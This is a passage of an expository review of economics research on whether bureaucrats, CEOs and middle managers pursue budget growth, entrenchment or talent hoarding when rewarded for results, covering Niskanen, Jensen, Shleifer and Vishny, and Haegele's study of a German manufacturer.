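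Bureau-shaping matters here because it treats an official's influence as separate from the size of the bureau. An official who gives up ten thousand clerks for regular meetings with the minister has probably become more influential, even though the bureau's budget would shrink. Tests of whether officials maximize budgets can miss this kind of influence-seeking.

### Tests using spending

Niskanen admitted his claims were hard to test. His best suggestion was to compare bureaus with private firms that do similar work, such as the Social Security Administration with insurance companies, or public hospitals with private ones. Miller and Moe cite several studies from the 1970s that found public suppliers relatively inefficient. These findings support the 1968 model less than they seem to, because a bureau that spends more than a firm to produce the same amount probably has slack, whereas the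 bureau in Niskanen's main example has none.

A more direct test uses the price the legislature pays per unit. In the example it pays 19,444 for 166.7 units, or 116.7 each. If the official cut output to 150 units, the legislature would pay more for each unit but only 18,750 in total. In Niskanen's model, cutting output cannot raise the total, because an official who could get more money by producing less would already have done so. Economists call this condition an elasticity of at least one, meaning that when the price per unit falls by 1 percent, the quantity rises by 1 percent or more. In the example it rises by 1.4 percent.

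Thomas McGuire checked Niskanen's theory in 1981 against other researchers' estimates. Conybeare reports that of the 19 elasticities in three studies, only 6 were greater than one. The other 13 suggest that bureaus were producing more than would have maximized their budgets. McGuire pointed out that most of the estimates came from local governments, where politicians know more about the services and are more involved in budget decisions than they may be in a national government. Conybeare objected that this didn't explain why well-informed politicians would push a bureau to produce even more than a budget-maximizing official wanted, when they should prefer less. He tentatively suggested that bureaus have less bargaining power than Niskanen assumed.

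The elasticities are evidence against Niskanen's model as a whole, but they can't show which part of it is wrong. Its prediction depends on both an assumption about what officials want and an assumption about what they can get by bargaining. If the bargaining assumption is false, officials may still have wanted the largest budgets possible.

According to Conybeare, Niskanen found in a 1975 test that some bureaus received larger budgets after a merger than they would have received separately, and took this as a sign that size gives a bureau more power. Size may well have that effect, but governments also tend to merge bureaus when they have decided to give a subject more attention, which would raise the budget whatever the officials wanted.

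People sometimes cite the growth of government as evidence too. *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (Kiewiet 1991) describes Thomas Borcherding's estimate that rising public demand accounts for only about half of public-sector growth. Ambitious officials could be responsible for some of the other half, but so could anything else that Borcherding's measures of income, wealth and population missed. Conybeare adds that Niskanen's model is about how large a bureau will be and doesn't by itself explain why government should keep growing.

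Kiewiet's chapter appeared in a collection edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion that summarized the first two decades of tests. Weimer refers readers to it and calls the record of Niskanen's model mixed. He notes that researchers can't test the model without assuming something about how closely the legislature supervises the bureau. The revised version is even harder to test, because an official who fails to win a larger budget may have taken the gain as perquisites instead.

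### Whether growth pays

The theory also depends on officials benefiting when their agencies grow. Niskanen put salary first on his list of things that rise with the budget, and salaries are easy to check. In *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group*, Johnson and Libecap (1994) describe a test they published in 1989. They took samples of 15,000 US federal employees in 1980 and 1985, adjusted for differences between the employees, and estimated how much pay had risen in each of 45 agencies. They then tested whether pay had risen faster in the agencies that had grown.

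Only one of Johnson and Libecap's many tests found that an agency's growth had a positive and statistically significant effect on its employees' earnings. In that test, employees of an agency that doubled in size earned an estimated 4.4 percent more than those in an agency that hadn't grown. The effect was no longer significant when Johnson and Libecap left out the Department of Defense.

Johnson and Libecap attribute this to civil service rules. The employees in the sample were on a national pay scale, so everyone got raises at the same time, regardless of how their own agency had fared. Promotion depended heavily on seniority. The government also hired from outside at every level, so new posts in a growing agency could go to people who didn't already work there. In large private firms, by contrast, there is some evidence that salaries rise as the organization grows.

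They also considered whether federal employees might benefit from the growth of the government as a whole. Between 1949 and 1990 the number of employees on the national pay scale grew by 83 percent, but Congress did not grant larger raises when the number grew faster. Over the same years state and local governments expanded their workforces by 292 percent and the federal government by 63 percent, yet federal pay remained 22 to 39 percent higher than state and local pay.

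These results seriously weaken the claim that ordinary civil servants have a financial stake in growth. They count less against Niskanen's theory, which concerns the person in charge, because nearly all of the 15,000 employees sampled were subordinates. Niskanen also listed power, patronage and reputation among a bureau head's motives, and pay scales don't measure those.

Federal employees did pursue influence through their unions. Johnson and Libecap argue that the employees owed their good pay mainly to union lobbying for favorable civil service rules. In the 1989–90 election cycle, the letter carriers' political fund alone gave candidates about $1.7 million. The unions' contributions went disproportionately to members of the House committee responsible for the civil service, even after allowing for party and the number of federal workers in each member's district. Supervisors also raised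 pay by moving jobs into higher grades than the work justified. Between 1980 and 1985, this added about 3 percent to the typical employee's pay, beyond what Congress had authorized.

Government workers put a good deal of effort into gaining influence even though their pay depended very little on results. This is some evidence against the idea that people seek influence because they are rewarded for results. But such rewards might have made these workers seek even more influence, and private-sector unions also lobby.

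### What officials say they want

Another approach is to ask officials directly. Dolan (2002), in *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?*, compared the views of the US government's top career executives with those of the general public, using surveys and interviews from 1996 and 1997. According to Government Executive (2002), a magazine for federal managers, the surveys covered 15 government programs. The executives were keener than the public to raise spending on only two, the environment and foreign aid. Forty-seven percent of the public wanted to spend more on Social Security, but fewer than 10 percent of the executives did.

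The executives didn't make much of an exception for their own agencies. Those at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their department handled. They thought public schools, which their department didn't handle, deserved an increase more than those programs did.

Dolan mentioned some reasons for caution. People tend to ask for more of everything in surveys while complaining that the government is wasteful, so almost anyone who knew the budget would look thrifty beside them. The executives also knew what the government was already spending and what was politically possible. And an official gives up nothing by being frugal in a questionnaire, and might still fight hard for the department's money when the budget office proposes a cut.

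The American State Administrators Project surveyed the heads of U.S. state agencies roughly twice a decade from 1964 and had collected more than 11,500 responses by 2008 (ASAP, 2021). In *Establishing a continuum from minimizing to maximizing bureaucrats*, Bowling, Cho and Wright (2004) used the eight surveys up to 1998 and found that agency heads differed widely in how much expansion they wanted, both within a single year and from one survey to the next. A substantial proportion wanted no expansion of their own agency's programs and spending, or no expansion of the overall state budget.

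In *From Maximizing to Minimizing*, Arapis and Bowling (2020) used about 9,500 responses from the project's surveys between 1974 and 2008 to study what leads an administrator to want no growth. Administrators' characteristics and attitudes mattered, as did the governor, the groups the agency served, and the state's budget rules and finances. Six of their eight surveys were also in the earlier study, so the two studies shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Arapis and Bowling also point out that administrators' preferences may differ from their budget requests. An administrator who wants no growth may still ask for more, expecting the legislature to cut the request.

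These surveys are fairly good evidence against the assumption that all officials want as much money as they can get. They are less informative about why some officials did want to expand. The head of a child protection agency may ask for more caseworkers because children are in danger or because running a larger agency is a better job, and would give the same survey answer in either case. Niskanen later accepted that some officials are zealots for what their bureau produces, and said he had been a zealot for efficiency when he was in government.

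### Money that expires

Most US federal agencies lose whatever they haven't spent by September 30, the end of the financial year, and officials often suspect that an agency with money left over will get less next time. In a 2017 paper on federal purchasing, Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the financial year as in an average week during the rest of it. The information technology projects they bought in that week also received substantially lower quality ratings than those bought at other times of year.

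Liebman and Mahoney attribute this spending to uncertainty rather than to officials wasting money to protect next year's allocation. An agency doesn't know in January what it will need that year, so its managers keep some money in reserve. By September they know how much of it they need, and they spend the rest on whatever is available, because even a poor project is worth more to the agency than money it has to give back. Officials who care about their agency's work would do this even if they didn't want the agency to grow. The deadline may also do some good, since an official who hates to waste money in September has a reason to plan better in the spring.

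The Department of Justice provides a rough test of the two explanations because it may carry unspent money into later years to pay for information technology. If its officials were mainly worried that a surplus would make the department look overfunded, they would still have about as much reason as officials elsewhere to spend everything by September 30. In an earlier version of the paper, Liebman and Mahoney reported only a small rise in the department's technology spending at the end of the year. This evidence covers only one department and one type of purchase, but it suggests that the year-end rush comes mostly from the expiry date.

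## Company executives: enlarging the firm and becoming hard to replace

Company executives provide better evidence about rewards for output than government budgets do, because a civil servant's pay rarely depends on what the bureau produces. Most executives own shares in the firm they run, so their wealth rises and falls with its results. Some own almost none of the company and others own a quarter of it, so researchers can compare executives who have a large financial stake in results with those who don't.

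Executives also receive salaries, bonuses and new shares from a board of directors, which the shareholders elect to oversee them. Boards tend to pay more at larger firms, so the same executive may be rewarded for both output and size, and these rewards can conflict.

### Cash that shareholders would rather have back

Jensen thought this conflict was worst in firms with a lot of free cash flow, which is the cash left over once a firm has funded every project that earns at least as much as investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. Shareholders want this money because they can earn more by investing it elsewhere. But managers who pay it out have less to control, and the next time they need money they will have to ask investors, who will want to examine their plans.

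Suppose a chief executive has $100 million of free cash. The best remaining project would earn 6 percent a year indefinitely, but shareholders could earn 10 percent elsewhere, so the project is worth only $60 million to them. A chief executive who owns 0.5 percent of the firm would lose $200,000 by going ahead. If running the larger firm adds $50,000 a year to the executive's pay for ten years, that raise is worth about $307,000 today, which is more than the loss, so the project goes ahead. An executive with 1 percent of the shares would lose $400,000 and would do better to pay out the cash.

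Jensen's main example was the oil industry. The price of crude oil rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and oil companies made large profits even as falling consumption left them with too much capacity. By 1984 the ten largest had combined cash flows of $48.5 billion. Jensen argued that they should have returned much of this money to shareholders, but they kept exploring for oil, although estimated returns ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for each dollar spent. They also bought companies in other industries. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment. Jensen counted these purchases among the least successful of the decade, though he partly blamed bad luck.

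Jensen's remedy was debt. Managers can promise higher dividends and later cut them, but if a firm borrows to buy back its own shares and then misses its payments, its lenders can take it to bankruptcy court. Share prices generally rose when firms exchanged new debt for their own shares and fell when they did the reverse, as one would expect if investors worried about how managers would spend spare cash. Debt also lowers a firm's taxes, but Jensen pointed out that this couldn't explain all of the price changes.

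The oil case is good evidence that managers spent too much, but weaker evidence about why they did. An executive who overestimated the future price of oil would have drilled too many wells even if they had nothing to gain from a larger company.

### What a takeover does for the chief executive's pay

Acquisitions are easier to study than exploration budgets because each one has a date, a price and a reaction from the stock market. Harford and Li (2007), in *Decoupling CEO Wealth and Firm Performance*, asked how chief executives (CEOs) fare when they buy other companies. According to the University of Washington's *CEOs reap financial benefits from mergers regardless of stock performance* (2007), they compared the acquiring CEO's wealth a year before and a year after each of 370 mergers of publicly traded US companies between 1993 and 2000. They counted salary, new grants of shares and options,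 and the value of the shares and options the CEO already held.

The shares of some acquirers lagged the market by roughly 52 percent. Even so, three-quarters of their CEOs ended up richer, because new grants more than made up for the losses on their existing holdings. CEOs still gained more from good mergers than from bad ones. After a merger, a CEO's wealth rose with the share price but was insensitive to poor performance.

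An arrangement like this can make a bad gamble attractive to a CEO. Suppose a merger is equally likely to add $500 million to the acquirer's value or to reduce it by $600 million. Shareholders would lose $50 million on average, but a CEO who would gain $5 million if the merger succeeded and break even if it failed would gain $2.5 million on average.

Harford and Li also found that boards did not reward CEOs for major capital spending. This is hard to explain if boards simply pay for size, because a new factory enlarges a firm too. Mergers may differ because they give CEOs an occasion to use their existing influence to get more pay. In a 2004 study of acquisitions from 1993 to 1999, Yaniv Grinstein and Paul Hribar found that CEOs with more power over the board received larger bonuses for completing a deal, and that the bonuses were unrelated to how well the deal turned out. They suggested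 that a CEO who wants higher pay needs a justification that shareholders will accept, and that the extra work of a merger provides one.

Later data make these findings look less general. Bargeron and Denis (2021), in *Acquisitions and CEO Compensation Changes*, examined deals from 1993 to 2018 worth at least 5 percent of the acquirer's market value. From 1993 to 2005, CEO pay rose about 8 percentage points more in years when a firm announced an acquisition it later completed. From 2006 to 2018, the difference was less than 3 points and not statistically significant. Nearly all of the extra increase came from deals paid for entirely with the acquirer's shares, which fell from 23 percent of acquisitions in the earlier period to 6 percent in the later one. Harford and Li's sample came from the years when such deals were common, and 73 percent of its acquisitions were stock deals.

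In the published version, *CEO Compensation Changes Following Acquisitions* (2026), Bargeron and Denis propose a more innocent reason for the raises. A company's sellers know more about its value than the buyer does. Paying in shares makes the sellers bear part of the loss if their company disappoints, but they may suspect that the buyer's shares are overpriced. The buyer's CEO can give them some reassurance by accepting more pay in those shares, but then needs higher total pay to compensate for the risk.

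In support of this, Bargeron and Denis found that raises after stock deals were larger when the acquirer or the deal was riskier, and when the CEO previously had little exposure to the share price. The raises also went mainly to CEOs whose pay had been low for their position, whereas a CEO who dominated the board would presumably have been well paid already. However, their explanation requires the sellers to know about the CEO's new pay before agreeing to the deal, and it is hard to observe whether they did.

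Low pay could itself give a CEO a selfish reason to buy a company. Seo and colleagues found that CEOs who earned less than their peers made more acquisitions, relied more on stock to pay for them, and afterwards received raises, mainly as long-term incentive pay. It is also unclear how firmly the new shares tie a CEO to the firm. In *Do They Walk the Talk?*, Devers, McNamara and colleagues found that acquiring CEOs tended to exercise options and sell shares after announcing a deal, especially if the share price had done well since.

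British CEOs seem to have had less to gain from bad acquisitions. In *The Impact of Mergers and Acquisitions on Executive Pay*, Guest found that UK companies raised their CEOs' pay by about as much after bad acquisitions as after good ones. But bad acquisitions did not make the CEOs richer, because the shares they already owned lost value. Guest also found that CEOs who did well out of one acquisition were more likely to make another.

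The best evidence that CEOs respond to a reward for size comes from a change in disclosure rules. Under a 2017 mandate, US companies began publishing the ratio of their CEO's pay to that of their workers. Dasgupta, Shu and Zhu, in *CEO Incentives and Acquisitions*, found that when a company first disclosed a relatively high ratio, the link between its CEO's pay and the firm's size weakened by 60 percent. These companies then made fewer large acquisitions and more small ones. The large acquisitions got better and the small ones got worse, as if the CEOs had started checking large deals more carefully and small ones less. However, publicity could have made CEOs more cautious in other ways, and the reward for good performance weakened at the same time. Dasgupta and colleagues rely on a theoretical model to argue that only the link with size affects how CEOs divide their attention between large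 and small deals.

### Investments that only one manager can run well

A CEO can lose the job even after doubling the size of the company. Entrenchment means making oneself costly or difficult to replace. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) gives the example of a secretary who organizes the office files so that nobody else can follow the system. The secretary uses the employer's time to become indispensable, and the employer might not notice until the secretary asks for a raise.

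Their model applies the same idea to CEOs, who can spend the firm's money on projects that suit their own abilities. In the model, the firm invests an amount *I* in one line of business, at a cost of *p* per unit. The profit before that cost is α*B(I)* under the current CEO and β*B(I)* under the best available successor, where α and β measure the two managers' ability in that business and α is larger. *B(I)* rises with investment, but each extra dollar adds less than the last.

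The CEO invests before negotiating pay with the board. The board allows the investment, perhaps because it can't judge the project, and the firm can't get the money back by selling what it has built. By the time they negotiate, the cost is the same whoever is in charge, so the board compares α*B(I)* with β*B(I)*. The difference, (α − β)*B(I)*, grows with the investment, and the CEO can demand part of it.

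The CEO also owns a fraction θ of the shares. The investment that suits the CEO best satisfies

θ[α*B′(I)* − *p*] + (1 − θ)*f′B′(I)*(α − β) = 0

*B′(I)* is the increase in *B* from a little more investment, and *f′* is the part of each extra dollar of difference that the CEO receives as pay. The first term is the CEO's share of what the firm gains or loses by investing a little more. The second is the resulting rise in pay, minus the part of it that the CEO bears as a shareholder. At the level of investment that makes the firm most valuable, the first term is zero but the second is still positive. The CEO therefore invests beyond that level, until the loss on the shares from investing a little more equals the net gain in pay.

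A hypothetical firm that invests *I* million dollars makes a profit, before the cost of the investment, of 20√*I* million dollars under its current CEO and would make 18√*I* million under a successor. The current CEO captures a tenth of the difference. The firm is most valuable when it invests $100 million.

| Who chooses the investment | Investment | Value before CEO's pay | CEO's pay | Left for all shareholders |
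|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 100 | 100.0 | 2.0 | 98.0 |
| CEO with 10% of the shares | 119 | 99.2 | 2.2 | 97.0 |
| CEO with 5% of the shares | 142 | 96.4 | 2.4 | 94.0 |
| CEO with 2% of the shares | 222 | 76.0 | 3.0 | 73.0 |

Compared with what the shareholders would choose, the CEO with 2 percent of the shares gains about $1 million in pay and loses about $0.5 million on those shares. The shareholders as a group lose $25 million. Shleifer and Vishny emphasized that the CEO's pay may be small next to the value of the firm, but the waste involved in raising it can be enormous.

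The board in this example can't fix the problem by replacing the CEO. Once the firm has spent $222 million, the business will bring in $298 million under the current CEO and $268 million under a successor, so even directors who realize the investment was a mistake will do better to keep the CEO who made it.

The shares are the closest thing in the model to a reward for output, and they reduce the investment. The investment rises because the CEO's pay depends on how much the firm would lose by hiring someone else.

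Because the investment has to be hard to undo, hiring many workers would not entrench a CEO, since a successor could dismiss them. Specialized factories and informal promises work better. If key employees trust the CEO personally to promote them later, some may leave when the CEO does. Shleifer and Vishny mention Steven Spielberg's threat to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, the chief executive, left the company. Ross was then one of the highest-paid CEOs in the United States.

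In the model, CEOs also have a reason to expand even if they don't value size itself. A railroad executive with spare cash might upgrade the railroad instead of paying dividends, because a CEO who is good at running railroads is worth more to a firm that owns more of them. But the same CEO might neglect a business that somebody else could run better. A CEO whose skills no longer suit the firm has reason to move the firm into a new industry. For example, a CEO with a marketing background whose company needs to cut costs might buy a firm with well-known brands.

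*Firm Diversification and CEO Compensation* (Rose and Shepard, 1994) tested part of this theory with data on 558 CEOs from 1985 to 1990. The CEO of a firm with two distinct lines of business earned 10 to 12 percent more in salary and bonus than the CEO of a similar firm with one. Entrenchment could explain the gap if CEOs had diversified their firms to become indispensable. But a firm with several businesses may simply be harder to run and need a more able CEO.

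If entrenchment explained the premium, newly appointed CEOs should have received a much smaller one, since they had not chosen the firm's mix of businesses, but the premium was about the same for 172 CEOs in their first year. A sitting CEO who diversified the firm should also have received a raise, but CEOs who did so earned less afterwards than otherwise similar CEOs who did not. These results are fairly strong evidence against entrenchment as an explanation for the higher pay. They are weaker evidence against the idea that CEOs enter new industries to avoid dismissal, because a CEO who did that might keep the job without getting a raise.

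Shleifer and Vishny acknowledged that most investments that build on a manager's strengths probably benefit shareholders. They also admitted that it would be extremely difficult to rule out the simpler explanation that managers invest in the projects they enjoy.

### Good results and a friendlier board

A CEO can also become hard to replace by doing well. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) presents a model in which directors and the CEO negotiate, openly or tacitly, over who will fill vacancies on the board. The CEO would like directors who are less inclined to scrutinize management. The directors have more reason to give way if they think, based on past performance, that the CEO is better than any replacement they could hire.

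Suppose that half of all candidates for CEO are excellent and half are ordinary. An excellent CEO has a good year with probability 0.7 and an ordinary one with probability 0.4. After three good years in a row, the board should think there is an 84 percent chance that its CEO is excellent, compared with 50 percent for a newcomer. The board now has more to lose if the CEO leaves, so if the CEO proposes an old friend for the next vacancy, the other directors may decide that it isn't worth a quarrel. About one ordinary CEO in sixteen will also have three good years in a row by luck and gain the same bargaining power.

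This is a very direct route from good results to influence, and the CEO can follow it without neglecting any work. The CEO gains influence because the board wants to keep them and can't be sure of finding a replacement as good, not because anyone offers it as a reward. The harm comes later, if the CEO's performance declines and the friendlier directors are slow to respond.

American CEOs have less direct control over board nominations than they once did, but they usually still approve the list of candidates, and shareholders almost always elect everyone on it. Researchers can therefore use the share of directors who joined after the CEO took over as a rough measure of the CEO's influence on the board.

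Studies of acquisitions disagree about whether a CEO's influence over the board leads to larger raises. Harford and Li found that firms with stronger boards continued to penalize their CEOs for poor performance after a merger. Guest found that in Britain the quality of a firm's governance made no difference to the raises. Bargeron and Denis found larger raises after stock deals at firms where the CEO had appointed fewer of the directors, the opposite of what one would expect if friendly boards were behind the raises.

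In *The CEO Pay Slice*, Bebchuk, Cremers and Peyer (2009) used the CEO's share of the total pay of a firm's top five executives as a different sign of dominance. That share averaged 35 percent across about 2,000 US firms from 1993 to 2004. Firms whose CEOs took a larger share had lower market values relative to their assets, after adjusting for industry and other differences. The stock market reacted less favorably to their acquisition announcements. These firms were also less likely to replace the CEO after bad performance, and more likely to raise the CEO's pay when the whole industry had a lucky year.

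A CEO who had gained power over the board might well produce this pattern. But a struggling firm might also need one outstanding leader and have to pay for one, in which case the firm's low value would cause the large slice. Bebchuk and colleagues tried to allow for this in several ways, such as looking at changes within the same firm over time, and the relationship remained. They still regarded it as a correlation, and warned that some firms with a large slice would be worse off if they reduced it.

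### The quiet life

If executives want larger firms for their own sake, those who no longer fear losing their jobs should expand the most. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this in a 2003 paper using laws that many US states passed in the 1980s to make hostile takeovers harder. In a hostile takeover, a buyer bypasses the managers and persuades the shareholders to sell, often to replace the managers. The laws therefore protected executives from one of the main penalties for poor results.

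The protection depended on the state where a firm was incorporated, which is often not where it operates. Two factories in Ohio could belong to firms incorporated in different states, only one of which had passed a law. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare factories in the same local economy whose managers had different degrees of protection.

The protected firms closed fewer old plants, but they also opened fewer new ones. They paid their workers more, especially white-collar workers, and their productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers may prefer a quiet life to building an empire. Closing a plant means confronting its workers, and opening one is a lot of trouble, so a manager who wants to avoid difficulty has reason to do neither.

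The result resembles Niskanen's later view that officials take some of their gains in comfort. The evidence is limited, though, because many firms had their own takeover defenses, so the laws may have added less protection than they appeared to. Building plants is also only one way to enlarge a company.

These findings are hard to reconcile with a liking for power, but they fit Shleifer and Vishny's theory reasonably well. They suggested that shareholders might give a CEO some protection from competition for the job, or generous severance pay, because a secure CEO has less reason to waste money on becoming indispensable. *Executive Compensation and the Optimality of Managerial Entrenchment* adds another possible benefit of security. Owners may want to postpone part of a manager's pay so that the manager cares about what happens later. A manager who could lose the job before then will doubt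 the promise, but giving the manager some control makes it credible.

The laws weakened the pressure for results, and managers responded by expanding their firms less. That pressure may have been driving them to expand, or managers under less pressure may do less of everything, including what their shareholders want. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since productivity also fell.

### Executives who own more of the firm

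Owning shares gives an executive a reason to avoid wasteful growth. But shares usually carry votes, and an executive with enough votes can be very difficult to remove. Rewarding results with shares may therefore give an executive influence, even if the executive only wanted the money.

Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988), in *Management Ownership and Market Valuation*, looked for both effects in 371 of the largest US industrial firms in 1980. They compared the fraction of shares owned by the board of directors, which includes top managers, with Tobin's Q, the market value of a firm divided by the replacement cost of its physical assets. Tobin's Q averaged 0.85 in their sample.

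As the board's stake rose from nothing to 5 percent, Tobin's Q rose by about 0.3. Between 5 and 25 percent, Q fell to roughly where it had started. Above 25 percent it rose slowly, although only 52 of the firms were in that range. Morck and colleagues suggested that a larger stake always gives directors a stronger interest in the firm's value, but that between 5 and 25 percent they also become much more secure in their positions. Above 25 percent, they suggested, directors are about as secure as they can be, so further shares mainly strengthen that interest.

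This reading is plausible, but the data are rather untidy. Morck and colleagues chose the breaks at 5 and 25 percent partly because they fitted the data best, and the theoretical reasons for those exact numbers are weak. A comparison across firms in a single year also can't show that ownership changed their value, because executives may have been more willing to hold shares in firms with good prospects.

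Executives' share of the votes can differ from their financial stake in the company. Morck and colleagues cite a study of 45 large companies that had two classes of stock with different voting rights. At the median, top managers held 57 percent of the votes but only 24 percent of the claim on the company's earnings. A company could instead give executives a large financial stake with few votes, which would reward them for results without making them so hard to remove.

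The clearest evidence that ownership restrains expansion concerns diversification, which means running several unrelated businesses in one company. Denis, Denis and Sarin (1997), in *Agency Problems, Equity Ownership, and Corporate Diversification*, found that firms were less diversified when managers or large outside shareholders owned more of the shares. In *Managerial Incentives And Corporate Diversification Strategies* (1997), they describe the diversification that managers maintained as reducing the firm's value. A manager with a substantial stake would bear more of that loss than one with few shares.

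Managers who held more shares built less sprawling companies, so a reward for results is not enough on its own to make people accumulate influence. Shares differ from the targets that job-training centers and English hospitals had to meet, because a share price reflects investors' view of the entire business. A CEO who buys an unprofitable subsidiary increases the firm's sales but usually lowers its share price. In terms of the earlier repair-shop example, the share price measures something close to what the principal wants, so managers who gain influence in ways that harm the firm also reduce their own reward.

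Denis and colleagues also found that firms became less diversified around the time of takeover threats, financial distress or changes in management. It seems that managers with few shares seldom gave up businesses unless pressured. This fits with research cited by Shleifer and Vishny, which found that acquisitions that reduced shareholders' wealth were made especially by managers with small stakes.

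Cause and effect are again hard to separate. Managers who planned to diversify may have avoided holding many shares, or sold them afterwards. Goranova, Alessandri and colleagues (2007), in *Managerial ownership and corporate diversification*, raised the possibility that ownership affects diversification and vice versa. Ownership could also encourage diversification, because an executive with a fortune tied up in one company can reduce the risk by having it enter other industries, even if outside shareholders, who can spread their own investments, would prefer that it didn't.

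Research on acquisitions is less consistent than research on diversification. In a 2001 study cited by Bargeron and Denis, Sudip Datta and colleagues found that acquirers with more equity-based executive pay paid lower premiums and got a better reaction from the stock market. In a 2007 study they also cite, Jie Cai and Anand Vijh found that CEOs with more valuable holdings of stock and options were more likely to make acquisitions and paid higher premiums. Options may partly explain these mixed results. They gain value when the share price rises but can't fall below zero, so a CEO with many options and few shares has less to lose from a bad acquisition.

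Jensen described how leveraged buyouts left executives with a great deal to lose. In a leveraged buyout, investors use borrowed money to buy a company and take it off the stock market. Top managers often received 15 to 20 percent of the shares, and the company might owe ten dollars for every dollar its owners had put in. The managers could become rich if they sold weak businesses and stopped investing in poor projects, but their shares could become worthless if the company fell behind on its debt. They also answered to a few investors who controlled the board and watched them closely, so the results weren't due to the shares alone. By the mid-1980s only a handful of these companies had gone bankrupt, but Jensen cautioned that they had yet to go through another recession.

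## Withholding people and information from superiors

Middle managers and ordinary employees rarely control an investment budget or influence who sits on the board. But they often know things their superiors don't, such as which team member is ready for promotion or how much a department could produce. If they are rewarded for results, they may benefit from keeping some of this to themselves.

### Talent hoarding at a large manufacturer

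*Talent Hoarding in Organizations* (Haegele, 2024) comes closer than most studies to testing whether rewarding results leads people to hold on to resources. It uses the records of more than 30,000 white-collar employees and managers who worked in Germany for one of Europe's largest manufacturers between 2015 and 2018. A typical team had one manager and six workers doing similar jobs, so anyone who wanted a promotion usually had to leave the team. Ninety-seven percent of internal applications were for posts outside the applicant's team. The firm expected managers to help their workers' careers, but neither paid them for this nor checked whether they did.

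On average, about a third of a manager's pay depended on performance. The manager's supervisor rated that performance, based partly on the team's results.

In a survey answered by 62 percent of the managers, Haegele asked how often leaders might need to dissuade a team member from looking at jobs in another department because of the team's immediate needs or performance goals. According to the *Supplemental Appendix to "Talent Hoarding in Organizations"* (Haegele, 2026), 25 percent answered "never," 62 percent "sometimes" and 13 percent "often" or "very often."

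The question was about leaders in general, which probably made it easier to answer honestly, but the 75 percent who reported hoarding had not necessarily done it themselves. A few notorious managers could have led many colleagues to answer "sometimes." Some respondents may also have been thinking of a manager who asks someone to wait until after a deadline. Other answers show more directly that managers saw a conflict of interest. Fifty-five percent agreed that developing talent creates one because developed workers are more likely to leave, and only 36 percent thought the firm valued their effect on careers as much as their effect on team performance.

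To find hoarding in the firm's records, Haegele compared two ratings that each manager gave to the same worker at the same time. Other departments couldn't see the performance rating. The potential rating measured readiness for a higher post, and the personnel department circulated lists of the workers who scored well on it. A manager who wanted to keep a good worker could give a high performance rating but a low potential rating, which kept the worker off those lists.

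Haegele estimated how likely each worker was to get a high potential rating, given the worker's performance rating, job and personal characteristics. She averaged the gap between the predicted and actual ratings for each manager. A manager with an average gap of zero had a 66.5 percent chance of giving a high potential rating to a worker with the top performance rating. The chance was 44 percent for a manager one standard deviation further toward hoarding.

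The workers whom managers had underrated tended to perform well in their next jobs, which suggests that many of the low ratings were wrong, even if some managers were strict judges of potential. Experienced managers were no less likely to underrate people, so inexperience doesn't explain the errors.

Haegele classed roughly the top third of managers on this measure as prone to hoarding. Because the cutoff is relative, it can show which managers hoard more but not how many hoard. Performance-related pay made up 81 percent of total pay for managers at the 90th percentile and 12 percent for those at the 10th. Those at the 90th were 13 percentage points more likely to be in the hoarding group. Managers in fields where outsiders couldn't easily see individual achievements, such as finance and logistics, were 4 percentage points more likely to be in it.

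Hoarding was more common in small teams. A manager with two or three workers was about 13 percentage points more likely to be in the hoarding group than a manager with twelve. This makes sense if managers are worried about results, since losing one worker of three does more damage than losing one of twelve. Haegele found similar patterns when she looked at which managers kept their workers out of prestigious training courses.

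The link with pay is only a correlation, because the firm did not assign performance pay at random. Haegele's comparison adjusted for managers' age, sex, nationality, education and years at the firm, but not for their rank. Senior managers may have more performance pay and also supervise people whose next promotion would be to an unusually demanding job, which would justify lower ratings of those people's potential.

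### What happens when the manager is leaving

A manager who is about to move to another team has little reason to hoard workers. Managers at the firm usually learned of a move two or three quarters in advance and had to tell their teams as soon as possible. Haegele studied 1,359 such moves and found that the share of workers applying for another job in the firm rose by 2.3 percentage points in the quarter when the manager left, up 78 percent from the usual 2.9 percent. The share returned to normal soon after the new manager arrived.

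For every 100 workers whose manager left, about 2.3 applied who otherwise wouldn't have, and about 1.1 more than usual got a new job. Dividing the second number by the first gives the success rate of the additional applicants, which Haegele put at 49.1 percent, compared with 27.6 percent for the average applicant. The people who had been holding back were therefore unusually good candidates. Of the additional applicants, 17.7 percent got a new job and were outperforming their new teammates a year later.

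These figures don't measure what the firm lost. If the additional applicants had stayed in their current jobs, somebody else would have filled most of the posts, so the firm's loss is the difference between the two candidates.

The end of hoarding seems to explain the increase in applications better than two alternatives do. Workers and their manager were probably not all fleeing a team in trouble, because departures from the firm didn't increase and applications didn't rise when a manager tried to move and failed. Loyalty to the manager is also an unlikely reason, because the increase was about as large among workers who had known the manager for three months or less.

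The pattern of applications fits hoarding better. Applications rose by 3.4 points when a manager prone to hoarding left and by 1.4 points when one of the least prone managers left. The best-qualified quarter of workers responded much more than the least-qualified quarter. Applications for jobs at the same location, which a manager would be more likely to hear about, roughly doubled, while those for jobs elsewhere rose by less than half. In a separate survey, 41 percent of employees said they were afraid to apply for internal jobs in case their manager found out.

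Some workers may also have wanted to avoid an unknown new boss. That worry would begin when the manager announced the move and fade once the replacement settled in, so its timing would be much the same. The worry doesn't easily explain why workers responded more when a hoarding manager left, but it could account for part of the increase. Haegele accepts that factors unrelated to hoarding may have contributed.

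A larger problem is that a manager who leaves a team loses every reason to keep its best people, not just the bonus. Even a manager on a flat salary would, after leaving, no longer have to replace a good worker who moved on or do without a capable colleague. The study shows fairly convincingly that managers held workers back while they had a stake in the team, but not how much less they would have done so without performance pay.

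The managers mostly cited the difficulty of replacing people. Sixty-eight percent said that leaders would be more likely to support careers if replacements were easier to find, while only 21 percent said that a financial reward for developing talent would have this effect. One wrote that the firm cut positions when the people in them moved or even died, so managers feared having to do the same work with a smaller team. In the American Economic Association interview, Haegele suggested that firms help managers with succession planning and consider their record of developing talent when evaluating them.

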